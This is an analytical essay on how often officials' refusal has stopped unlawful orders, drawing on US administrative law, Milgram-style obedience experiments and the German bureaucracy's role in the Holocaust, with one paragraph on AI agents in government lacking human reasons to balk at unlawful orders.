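# How often bureaucratic refusal has actually stopped unlawful executive action

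## What counts as a refusal that stopped an unlawful order

Bureaucratic refusal is a government official's decision not to carry out an order from above. It matters most when the order is unlawful and comes from a head of government, because leaders seldom do such things themselves. They rely on prosecutors to file charges, tax inspectors to open audits, and soldiers to make arrests. Many people therefore assume that a leader who sets out to break the law will find too few officials willing to help. The historical record can show how often this has happened, but only after we decide what counts as a refusal, which orders were unlawful, and when a refusal can be said to have stopped one.

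This matters more because courts cannot enforce the law by themselves. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo (2018) examined thousands of US court opinions, along with briefs and docket sheets, to find out what happens when federal agencies disobey judges. Trial judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt, a formal finding that someone has defied a court, but higher courts blocked the fines and jail terms in all but a few minor instances. The contempt findings still had some effect, which Parrillo attributes to shame, because officials belong to professional circles where defying a judge is a disgrace.

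Even an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, usually constrains a president through subordinates. Parrillo notes that US law has not settled whether a judge may enjoin a president personally, but that judges can generally enjoin the subordinates who would have to carry out the president's order. If those subordinates do not feel bound by the judge, the injunction has little effect.

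Recent US litigation has strained that reliance. In September 2026 a federal appeals court was still hearing argument about whether a judge could investigate officials for criminal contempt over flights that took more than 100 Venezuelan men to a Salvadoran prison in defiance of a court order. Most of the appeals judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026), but the men had been flown out in 2025. Judges also depend on officials to tell them what the government has done, and normally presume that officials have acted properly. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 that gave courts grounds to stop presuming this.

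Automation could remove staff from the chain of command entirely. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that human subordinates have reasons to balk at unlawful orders, including fear of prosecution under a later president, whereas AI agents would by default be built to obey. How much protection against unlawful orders would be lost depends on how much those subordinates were providing.

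### Whom a leader can dismiss

Career officials are government employees hired on merit who stay when administrations change. Elected leaders choose political appointees and can usually remove them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, wrote in Good Authority around 2021 that the US executive branch had 2.1 million career employees and 4,000 appointees.

An official's job category is a poor guide to whether they will refuse an order, because the line between career officials and political appointees is not sharp. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Ingber describes career officials who move into appointed posts and appointees who "burrow" into career ones. An appointee running an office of civil servants may come to share their view of a dispute and argue for it against the White House. The director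 of the FBI is a political appointee, yet by tradition is about as independent of the president as a career prosecutor.

The category does affect what the leader can do next. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary and have an acting secretary in place the same day. More officials became exposed to this in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that subordinates who exercise executive power must be removable at will. The Court struck down the law that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the heads of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal, among the officials now affected.

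Most career employees are harder to remove because they can appeal to that board, though some, including FBI agents, cannot, according to Good Authority. Members of the Federal Reserve's board have firmer protection. On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court declined, five to four, to let the president remove one of them while her case continued. The administration had said it was firing her for cause but had not let her argue her side, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

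A president cannot dismiss some officials. Federal judges hold office "during good behaviour", and state officials answer to their own voters, governors or legislatures. If a state official refuses, the president cannot replace him with someone more willing. He has to persuade, threaten, sue or find a way around the refusal.

### Forms of refusal

An official who openly refuses an order withholds a signature or labor, and the effect depends on whether anyone else can supply it. If many people could do the job, the leader can turn to another of them, but if a statute gives the power to one named office, the refusal may delay the order until the leader puts someone else in that office.

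Resignation spares the official from taking part and can warn the public, but it also makes room for a successor and ends the official's access to what happens next. A threat to resign keeps both the access and the leverage. It works only on a leader who would mind the departure, so a threat from ten senior people at once should carry more weight than a threat from one. Such joint action is uncommon. Ingber observes that government work is hierarchical and divided into small pieces, which makes organised resistance very hard to arrange.

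Delay can give a judge time to rule or last until an election, and the official responsible may never have to admit to it. That also makes it hard to identify afterwards. Large organisations are slow whether or not anyone objects to the order, which Ingber calls "neutral friction", and slowness counts as a refusal only when an official intends it as one. When President Trump announced on Twitter in July 2017 that transgender people could not serve in the military, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that nothing would change until the defence secretary had received the president's direction and issued guidance. Ingber reads this apparent defiance as an officer waiting for an order to arrive through the normal channels, not as a refusal.

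Leaking differs slightly from refusal, because an official can leak an order and still carry it out. A leak's effect depends on how other people react, and if the public ignores it, the leaker has taken a serious risk (a criminal one, where the information is classified) for little result. Leaking belongs with refusal mainly because it can bring in a court, a legislature or an angry public that makes someone else's refusal succeed.

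### Four outcomes

Suppose a president orders the national tax agency to audit a newspaper columnist who has criticised him, the director of audits refuses, and an official inquiry later finds the order illegal. What happens after the refusal falls under one or more of four codes.

| Code | Meaning | In the tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The action did not happen, and refusal was a main reason | The president lets the matter drop because the director will not sign; there is no audit |
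| Delayed or narrowed | The action happened later, or in a reduced form, because of refusal | The director stalls for five months, then approves a check of one year's return instead of six |
| Carried out by others | The leader replaced or bypassed the official, and the action went ahead | The president dismisses the director, and the deputy signs |
| No effect | Refusal changed neither the timing nor the content of the action | An agency lawyer resigns in protest, but the audit never needed her approval and starts on schedule |

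A single refusal can receive two codes. If a director refuses an order and it takes a month to find a deputy who will carry it out, the order is coded as both delayed and carried out by others. A month's delay might matter a great deal to a columnist in the last month of an election campaign.

The code "stopped" requires the most evidence. The audit may not have taken place because the president lost interest, or because a judge blocked it the morning after the director refused, in which case the judge deserves most of the credit. There must be some sign that the order was still active, that the refusal reached the person who gave the order, and that he gave up at least partly because of the refusal. Enough time must also pass, because if a new director opens the same audit two years later, the refusal only delayed it.

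### Why the record misleads

Refusals make news more often than quiet compliance does. If officials refused ten of 100 unlawful orders and three of those refusals stopped the action, newspapers and memoirs might record all ten refusals but only five of the 90 cases of compliance. A historian working from that record would find refusal in two-thirds of the 15 cases and conclude that one unlawful order in five gets stopped. The true base rates, meaning shares of all unlawful orders whether or not anyone recorded them, are one in ten for refusals and three in 100 for refusals that stopped the action.

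The bias appears even in writing that tries to be fair to both groups. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, open with two American cases. Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. "Many" Social Security Administration employees, afraid of losing their jobs, kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency access to records after a court had prohibited it. Gotbaum and O'Keefe name Mergen but neither name nor count the employees who complied, though there were evidently more of them.

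Counts can also miss successful resistance. Much of what Ingber counts as resistance is ordinary office work, such as asking a question in a meeting or writing a memo about the risks, and a bad idea abandoned at that stage may leave no record. No count includes orders that leaders never gave because they expected officials to refuse. The famous cases can therefore overstate or understate how often refusal works, and adding more of them does not fix this. A better estimate has to start with a complete list of orders, or of people who received the same order, and then record how each recipient responded.

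It can also be hard to classify an order as unlawful, because courts often rule long after the official had to decide whether to obey, and their answer can change on appeal. In March 2025, President Trump fired Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any of the causes the statute required. A 1935 precedent supported her case, and a district court declared the removal unlawful, but the Supreme Court had reversed that ruling by the end of June 2026. A personnel officer who had refused to process the dismissal would have been upholding the law as the district court read it, but obstructing a lawful order under the Supreme Court's decision.

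Officials who break the law can exploit the same uncertainty. Parrillo found that agencies facing contempt hardly ever claim a right to disobey. They usually argue that they have complied with the injunction, properly read.

An official who refuses an order risks being wrong about whether it is unlawful, and may not find out until after losing the job. Under the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, the US government may not fire, demote or otherwise punish a federal employee for refusing an order that would violate a law, rule or regulation. But as Gotbaum and O'Keefe explain, a body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, not the employee, decides whether the order would have done so, and the president can now dismiss that board's members at will. Ingber sorts acts of resistance into four zones: those the law requires, those within an official's authority, those that are unauthorised but not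 illegal, and those that are illegal. Refusing to alter a report is required by law if the order was to falsify facts, but unauthorised if the disagreement was only about policy.

The most reliable test of unlawfulness is a finding by a court or an official inquiry. But when a refusal succeeds completely, the order is never carried out and there is probably no lawsuit, so the clearest successes are the least likely to end in a judgment. Where no finding exists, one can only report who called the order unlawful and who disputed it.

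### Two expectations

Some writers expect civil servants to be a strong check, restraining the president from inside when Congress and the courts fail. Ingber calls this the "benevolent constraints" account. Its fiercest opponents, who speak of a "deep state", largely agree about what officials can do, but are alarmed by it. If both camps are right about that power, the record should contain many unlawful orders that were stopped because someone refused, and a fair number of those refusals should come from people the leader could have dismissed.

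The rival view is that officials do as they are told. A superior can reassign the work, colleagues frown on people who make trouble, and dissenters are left out of meetings or lose their jobs. Ingber cites research showing that senior US civil servants are highly responsive to a president's policy decisions, and says that the rare cases of organised dissent over policy led to attempts at persuasion, such as memos, but no significant disobedience. These findings mostly concern lawful policies, which civil servants are supposed to carry out, so they are weaker evidence about unlawful orders. Still, if this view is right, officials should routinely comply, and those who refuse should usually be replaced.

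Officials who use their discretion may not use it to uphold the law. Shinar argues in *Dissenting from Within* that officials' conscious resistance to the laws they administer is pervasive and unavoidable, and that they resist through interpretation and priority-setting as well as open defiance. Ingber cites reports that in early 2017, US border agents supported the president's travel ban by defying court orders to halt deportations.

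Ingber's position is between the two camps. She argues that officials draw their power to resist from statutes, courts and Congress, so their resistance cannot outlast the failure of those institutions. If she is right, refusals should hold when a judge or legislature supports them and otherwise give way, which is a more specific prediction than either camp makes.

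## Laboratory experiments on obedience and refusal

In a laboratory, a researcher can give every participant the same order and record every response, so the count includes people who quietly comply. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 1961 and 1962. His participants were ordinary townspeople instead of officials, and they were ordered to hurt someone, which is not quite the same as being ordered to break the law. But the experiments measured how often people refused, and Milgram varied the situation often enough to show how much that rate can change.

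### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first published experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, among them postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. Each man thought he was joining a study of memory and received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. At the laboratory he met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer. The participant and the accountant drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

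The experimenter strapped the learner, an accountant, into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that went from "Slight Shock" through "Danger: Severe Shock" to "XXX". After receiving a real 45-volt shock as a sample, the teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner's memory of them. He gave a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner, who actually received no shocks, gave about three wrong answers for each right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing from him after that. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

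If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The experimenter had no way to punish a refusal.

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five refused to go past that level, and another nine stopped over the next five switches. Many of those who continued sweated, trembled and stuttered.

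Milgram reported in *The Perils of Obedience* that 25 of 40 participants reached the end of the experiment, far more than predicted. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach the end. Psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand to do so in a version where the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts.

### Variations that resemble office work

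Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them, checking the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Of 740 participants, 43.6% gave the maximum shock, well below the famous result of roughly two-thirds. Rates for individual versions ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40. Several versions roughly resemble situations in government work.

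| What Milgram changed | Rough counterpart in an office | Gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the questions | Preparing the file for an action that a colleague carries out | 37 of 40 |
| The experimenter left after giving instructions | A superior in another building | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | Colleagues refuse first | 4 of 40 |
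| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | Superiors disagree | 4 of 20, or none, depending on the count |
| Participants chose the voltage themselves | A superior leaves the matter to the official's discretion | 1 of 40 |

The first row probably matters most for a bureaucracy, because few of the officials who help carry out an order perform the final act. Most look up an address, draft a letter or approve a payment, and over 90% of Milgram's participants were willing to do a comparable supporting task.

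Obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, and some participants hid their disobedience. Milgram wrote in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, that several participants gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered while assuring him by telephone that they were following instructions. They spared the learner without a quarrel, much like an official who stalls an order without objecting to it.

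Sources differ on how many participants obeyed to the end when two experimenters disagreed. Milgram's book reports none of 20, because participants stopped almost as soon as the two men contradicted each other. Haslam and colleagues treat the session as having two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so they used the second, in which four people reached the maximum. With a sample of 20, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. By either count, most people stopped once someone in authority told them they could.

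The last row suggests that participants had little wish to hurt anyone and escalated because the experimenter told them to. A leader who only hints at what he wants, to keep his name off the order, may therefore get less help than one who commands openly. But officials hoping for promotion might act on the hint.

### When a colleague refuses

In the version with rebellious peers, the participant shared the teaching with two actors. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone. Thirty-six of 40 participants refused to go on to the maximum shock. Haslam and colleagues found this to be one of the strongest effects in the series. Peers who urged the participant to obey made much less difference. With them, 29 of 40 gave the maximum shock, four more than without them.

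A later test casts some doubt on the power of a single dissenter. Ethics committees no longer allow researchers to repeat Milgram's full procedure, so in *Replicating Milgram* (2009) the American psychologist Jerry Burger ended each session at 150 volts, once it was clear whether the participant would continue. He chose that point because in one of Milgram's versions, 33 of 40 people had continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 had gone on to the end. In Burger's experiment, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were ready to continue. Another 30 first watched an actor refuse at 90 volts, and 19 of them (63%) were still ready to continue. Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that this difference was too small to be statistically significant.

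The two studies' results may be compatible because their designs differed. Milgram used two rebels and Burger one, and Burger's actor quit before the learner had seriously protested, when his refusal may have looked squeamish. Burger's participants also never reached the voltages at which most of those who followed Milgram's rebels had time to reconsider. On this evidence, I would not expect one early resignation in an agency to make the remaining staff much more likely to refuse, though two refusals in response to obvious harm might.

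### Shortened tests since 2009

Stopping at 150 volts limits what the newer figures can show. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, questioned how far Burger had replicated the original. If the participants willing to go past 150 volts had continued to the end at the same rate as Milgram's, about 55% of Burger's participants would have given the maximum shock, but nobody can check this.

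The Polish researchers Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues used a similar design in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017). They asked 80 people to press the first ten switches, and 90% pressed them all. Refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but the researchers warned that the sample was too small for strong conclusions, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The 90% should be compared with the 33 of 40 people who passed 150 volts in Milgram's version, not the 26 who finished.

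Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested whether a working relationship with the victim makes people more reluctant to obey. Half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him, while the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to continue through all ten switches, compared with four of the 40 who had not. That difference could easily be chance, although the experimenter had to prod those who had taught him significantly more often.

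### Nurses and students who received improper orders

Other researchers have tested whether people obey orders that break workplace rules. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, which reported an experiment on working hospital wards. A man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses, none of whom knew him, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. About half said afterwards that they had not noticed the excessive dose. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

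Rank and Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). They used Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and nurses may have become more assertive in the decade between the two studies, so it is unclear whether knowledge or conversation mattered more. Still, the result shows that professionals in a real hierarchy can refuse at very high rates when they recognise a dangerous order and have someone to ask about it.

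*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports the experiment closest to desk work. An experimenter told 149 Dutch university students about a study of sensory deprivation that had caused earlier volunteers to panic and hallucinate. He then asked them to write an enthusiastic statement recommending it to fellow students, without mentioning the harm. He left the room while they wrote, and they could report him to a research committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

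About 77% of the students wrote the statement and reported nothing, 14% refused, and 9% reported the experimenter. Of the 14 who reported him, nine had already written the statement. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, fewer than 4% predicted that they would comply, and nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report the experimenter. People who say they would refuse an improper order, including officials answering a survey, may be sincere but wrong about what they would do.

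### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

Obedience in Milgram's experiments was less alarming than it looked if participants guessed that the learner was safe. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished test from Milgram's archive and concluded that participants used common sense to judge whether the set-up was real and acted accordingly. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims about obedience* also describes recorded conversations after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not being harmed.

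Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American, 2024). In their reading of his data, participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and those who obeyed believed this about as strongly as those who refused. They also cite the participants' distress, which would be odd in people who knew the shocks were fake, and 20 replications, some closer to the original than others.

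Neither kind of self-report is very reliable, because someone who has just pressed a 450-volt switch to shock a stranger has good reason to say he never thought it was dangerous. Many participants were probably unsure and trusted Yale not to let anyone come to harm. An official given an order that may be illegal can similarly assume that the lawyers approved it.

Haslam and colleagues note that on the tapes the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so some people faced more pressure than the published procedure implies. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists have presented human nature, Milgram also refined the procedure in advance to get high compliance. This makes his baseline a poor estimate of how people respond to orders in general. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are less affected, unless the extra pressure varied from one version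 to another.

Milgram's participants also broke the experiment's rules. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Each shock was supposed to be one step in a five-step memory test. No fully obedient participant followed the test correctly throughout, and some read out the next question while the learner was screaming. The fully obedient participants made errors in 48% of their shock sequences, compared with 31% for those who later refused. Timing may explain some of the gap, because errors became more common as the protests grew, and the participants who refused stopped before the later stages. Still, the obedient participants kept pressing the shock switches after they had stopped following the scientific procedure that was meant to justify the shocks.

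### Why people obeyed

Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and feel less responsible for the result. Reicher, Haslam and Smith propose instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, a view summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership*. Their supporters point out that the experimenter's fourth prod, the only one that was plainly an order, reliably failed to make participants continue.

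Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth prod failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. They also cite a study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. Relatively few of Milgram's participants mentioned science when explaining themselves, though Haslam and Reicher (2018) argue in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that this is compatible with their theory. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) answer in *Multiple compliant processes* that several processes produced compliance, which seems the safest conclusion.

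People may obey partly because they dread a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis that sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping meant openly defying the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants finished when stopping required open defiance, compared with 11% when it did not.

If people obey because they share the leader's cause, a leader can reduce refusals by appointing believers. If they mainly dread confrontation, officials are likely to delay rather than openly refuse, and a leader can get more compliance by giving orders in person. Verbal objections are a poor sign of what someone will do. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 recordings, which found that obedient participants had tried to resist too. They protested and then continued, as a civil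 servant might write a critical memo and then carry out the policy.

### What carries over to officials

Milgram's participants could refuse without losing their payment, and they never had to work with the experimenter again, whereas an official who refuses may lose a salary, a pension and a profession. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of civilians and soldiers, raises a related concern about research on students, for whom obedience has less professional significance than for people who work in a hierarchy. For both reasons, laboratory experiments may overstate how often officials would refuse.

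Other differences suggest that officials may be more likely to refuse than Milgram's participants. Milgram acknowledged that his participants had only minutes to think, no one to consult and no clear standard for what a psychologist could demand. Officials often have days, colleagues, written rules and a legal department. The second nurse study suggests that such support can make refusal much more likely, and the version with two experimenters suggests that a contradictory instruction from a judge or a senior lawyer could have an even larger effect. However, a lawyer who says the order is lawful can make compliance easier.

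The experiments cannot show how often refusal stops an order, because nobody replaced a participant who quit, whereas a leader can usually ask someone else. If 35% of officials would refuse, as in Milgram's first experiment, and the leader can ask three officials in turn, the chance that all three refuse is 0.35³, or about 4%. If the order instead needs five officials, none of them replaceable, and each has a 65% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. That chance rises to about 68% if their tasks feel as remote from the harm as reading out questions did, and 92.5% comply at each step.

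These calculations assume that each official decides independently. If officials learn of one another's refusals, the later ones may be more likely to refuse, so a leader has a reason to keep the first refusal secret.

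## The documentary record of German officials in the Holocaust

Milgram wanted to understand how so many Germans could have helped to murder about six million Jews. The German record shows what happened after someone refused, which his laboratory could not. It is also less skewed than most records towards memorable refusals, because the Allies captured German files by the ton and historians could read letters whose writers had never expected an outsider to see them. After 1945 those writers had good reason to publicise any resistance, so if refusals are scarce in the record, they were probably scarce in fact.

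### Murder as office work

The political scientist Raul Hilberg used the captured files in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) to describe the genocide as a sequence of administrative steps, each of which made the next easier. Officials had to define who was a Jew before they could take Jews' property, and they could deport people more quickly from a ghetto than from homes across a city.

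| Step | An office that took part | A question for its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Interior Ministry | Does someone with two Jewish grandparents count as a Jew? |
| Expropriation | Finance Ministry | Who gets a deported person's pension? |
| Concentration | City governments in occupied Poland | Where does the ghetto boundary run? |
| Deportation | State railway | Which fare applies? |
| Killing | SS and police units | How do we dispose of the bodies? |

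Germany never had a ministry for Jewish affairs. Existing offices did the work, and most of the people involved had other duties. Even Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, was also responsible for resettling ethnic Germans.

The German railway needed almost no new procedures to deport Jews. *German Railroads, Jewish Souls*, by Hilberg, Browning and Hayes, describes an organisation with half a million civil servants and almost twice as many other employees, which carried about three million Jews. Eichmann's office sent its requests to Otto Stange, who handled special trains at the Transport Ministry. Regional schedulers then planned forty or fifty trains at a time, in meetings that also dealt with trains for labourers and the Hitler Youth. The railway carried Jews in freight cars but booked them as passengers so that it could charge fares. It charged half the third-class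 fare for groups of at least 400 and nothing for children under four.

Grobman's *The Holocaust as a Moral Choice* reports Hilberg's finding that nobody at the railway resigned or objected, and that hardly anyone asked for a transfer. Some people may have avoided the work without leaving a record, for instance by calling in sick, but they did not stop the trains. A fifty-car transport used about 0.04% of the 130,000 freight cars the railway readied for loading in the Reich each day, so the deportations did not need the cooperation of the whole workforce. The ministry would have had to replace only one scheduler if Stange had quit.

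### What officials could object to

In *Reflexionen*, the German text of his chapter "Reflections", Hilberg (2019) explains how officials dealt with their scruples. The regime tried to keep outsiders from learning about the killing and to involve anyone who did, so that no uninvolved witness was left to complain. Staff officers who visited a killing unit had to join in the shooting. The people closest to the killing thought it bad manners to discuss it, and even in secret reports they wrote "evacuation" or "special treatment".

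When concealment was not enough, officials made excuses. Hilberg lists several: a superior had given the order, they felt no personal hatred, the next man's task was the real crime, and nobody could stop the killing alone. Almost no official could have stopped it alone, so almost all of them could use the last excuse.

Officials could still object that a measure harmed Germans. They argued at great length about people of part-Jewish descent and Jews with non-Jewish spouses, and the regime never deported most of those living in Germany. This is probably the closest that officials came to saving a large group by argument. However, the regime also feared upsetting the German relatives, and the war ended before it had settled the matter.

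Complaints about the strain on the killers helped to make the killing more efficient instead of stopping it. In autumn 1941 Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, a senior SS commander in occupied Russia, warned Himmler, the head of the SS, that mass shootings were turning his men into nervous wrecks or brutes. The SS reduced the strain by using gas vans, gas chambers and foreign auxiliaries, who took over much of the killing of women and children.

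Moral objections were much rarer. Hilberg describes a director of the central bank named Wilhelm, who refused to help distribute property taken from Jews and told his superior that the bank did not deal in second-hand goods. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's expert on Jewish affairs, asked questions about killings in Riga and requested a transfer. A colleague then asked him to stop bothering their state secretary, whose position was difficult enough. Wilhelm Kube, who governed occupied White Russia, accused the local security police chief of employing sadists, but he protested mainly on behalf of Jews deported from Germany, whom he considered part of his own culture. Kube kept his post until an assassin killed him in 1943. None of these protests stopped the actions that provoked them.

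### The protest at Lodz

In October 1941 Friedrich Uebelhoer, the district president responsible for the Polish city of Lodz, tried to keep 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Roma out of its ghetto. He had no humanitarian record, and in 1939 he had ordered the Jews of his district to wear identifying marks.

On 4 October Uebelhoer sent Himmler a subordinate's report, with some of its conclusions underlined. According to Hilberg, the report warned that the newcomers would raise the density to seven people per room, and that the city would have to house them in factories, which would disrupt production. It also warned that hunger and epidemics would spread, and that the extra latrine ditches would breed flies that would eventually reach the German quarter. The report described the Roma as born arsonists.

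Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police under Himmler, cabled that the trains would arrive on schedule, as he had agreed with the Transport Ministry. Himmler answered more politely, expressing sympathy but remarking that people now used war production as a reason to oppose anything. He argued that because the ghetto's population had fallen, it could rise again. On arson, he said that Uebelhoer should announce that ten Roma would be shot for every fire.

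Uebelhoer wrote to Himmler again, accusing Eichmann of misrepresenting conditions in the ghetto. He proposed sending the transports to Warsaw instead, where, according to a Berlin magazine, the ghetto still had dance halls and bars. Himmler replied that Uebelhoer had forgotten he was addressing a superior, and refused to accept further letters from Uebelhoer's office. Heydrich complained about the insult to Eichmann to Uebelhoer's own superior, Arthur Greiser.

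The first trains arrived on 16 October. By 4 November, twenty of them had brought 20,000 Jews, including 5,000 each from Vienna and Prague and 4,200 from Berlin. Uebelhoer's letters therefore had no effect. Earlier complaints from local officials may have reduced the number, since Himmler had spoken in September of sending 60,000 Jews to Lodz. Even if they did, the reduction applied only to Lodz, and that autumn the regime sent other trains to Minsk, Riga and Kaunas.

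Arguing that the ghetto was overcrowded could not protect the people in it, because the regime was prepared to make room by killing them. In December 1941 the SS began gassing Jews at Chelmno, in Greiser's province. On 1 May 1942 Greiser told Himmler that the "special treatment" of 100,000 Jews would be complete within two or three months.

### Policemen who declined to shoot

Men who refused to carry out killings themselves usually escaped severe punishment. In *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), the historian David Kitterman examined 85 cases of Germans who had refused to execute civilians or prisoners. He found none in which the authorities had put a man to death for refusing, and more than half of the men had suffered no penalty. Others faced threats, reprimands or a stalled career. Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant who refused to have Soviet prisoners shot, was sent to the Buchenwald concentration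 camp. He had also told his men that they could lawfully refuse, which may have alarmed his superiors more than his own refusal.

These 85 cases cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate, because nobody knows how many thousands of men received similar orders. They also come largely from post-war testimony, which men shot for refusing could not have given. But defendants in hundreds of trials needed proof that refusal meant death, and none documented a case in which a man was killed for refusing.

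The killing at Józefów, a Polish village, comes closer to giving a rate of refusal. Christopher Browning reconstructed it in his 1992 book on Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to round up the village's Jews and shoot the women, children and elderly. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men, roughly 2.5% of the unit, stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting had started, or made themselves hard to find. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped, below the 35% who defied the experimenter in Milgram's first study.

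The battalion still shot about 1,500 people that day. Its commanders seem to have learned from the men's distress, because afterwards they left much of the shooting to auxiliaries and used the policemen mainly to clear ghettos and load people onto trains. Most of the men could do this work without trouble, as Milgram's results on supporting tasks would suggest. A policeman who stepped out at Józefów could avoid murdering anyone that day, but he did not slow the killing, and by the end of 1943 the battalion had helped to kill at least 83,000 Jews.

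### A judge who asked for the law

Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, supervised the guardianship of people with mental disabilities. In 1940 he noticed that many of his wards were dying after transfers to other institutions, and worked out that the state was killing them. He wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, filed a murder complaint against the head of Hitler's private chancellery, and ordered hospitals not to move his wards without his consent.

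Gürtner showed Kreyssig a letter in which Hitler had authorised the killing. Kreyssig answered that the letter could not make the killing lawful. Gürtner told him that a man who could not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. The ministry pushed him into retirement on a pension, and he spent the rest of the war on his farm.

His orders may have given some of his own wards more time, but the programme continued and had killed about 70,000 people by August 1941. Hitler then halted the central gassing operation, soon after a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings from the pulpit. Doctors kept killing patients less conspicuously until 1945, and many of the programme's staff later ran death camps in Poland.

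Kreyssig was unusual among senior lawyers. In April 1941 the acting justice minister, Franz Schlegelberger, summoned the presidents of the higher courts and the chief prosecutors to Berlin for a briefing on the programme, and none of them objected.

Kreyssig had a good case in German law. The penal code still made murder a crime, and Hitler never enacted a statute permitting the killing of patients or Jews. Military law made a soldier liable for obeying an order he knew was meant to bring about a crime. But the people who could have prosecuted the killers treated Hitler's wishes as law, and the SS punished unauthorised murders selectively. Hilberg quotes an SS judge's opinion on people who killed Jews without orders. The judge recommended no punishment if their motives were purely political, unless discipline required it, and prosecution if their motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual.

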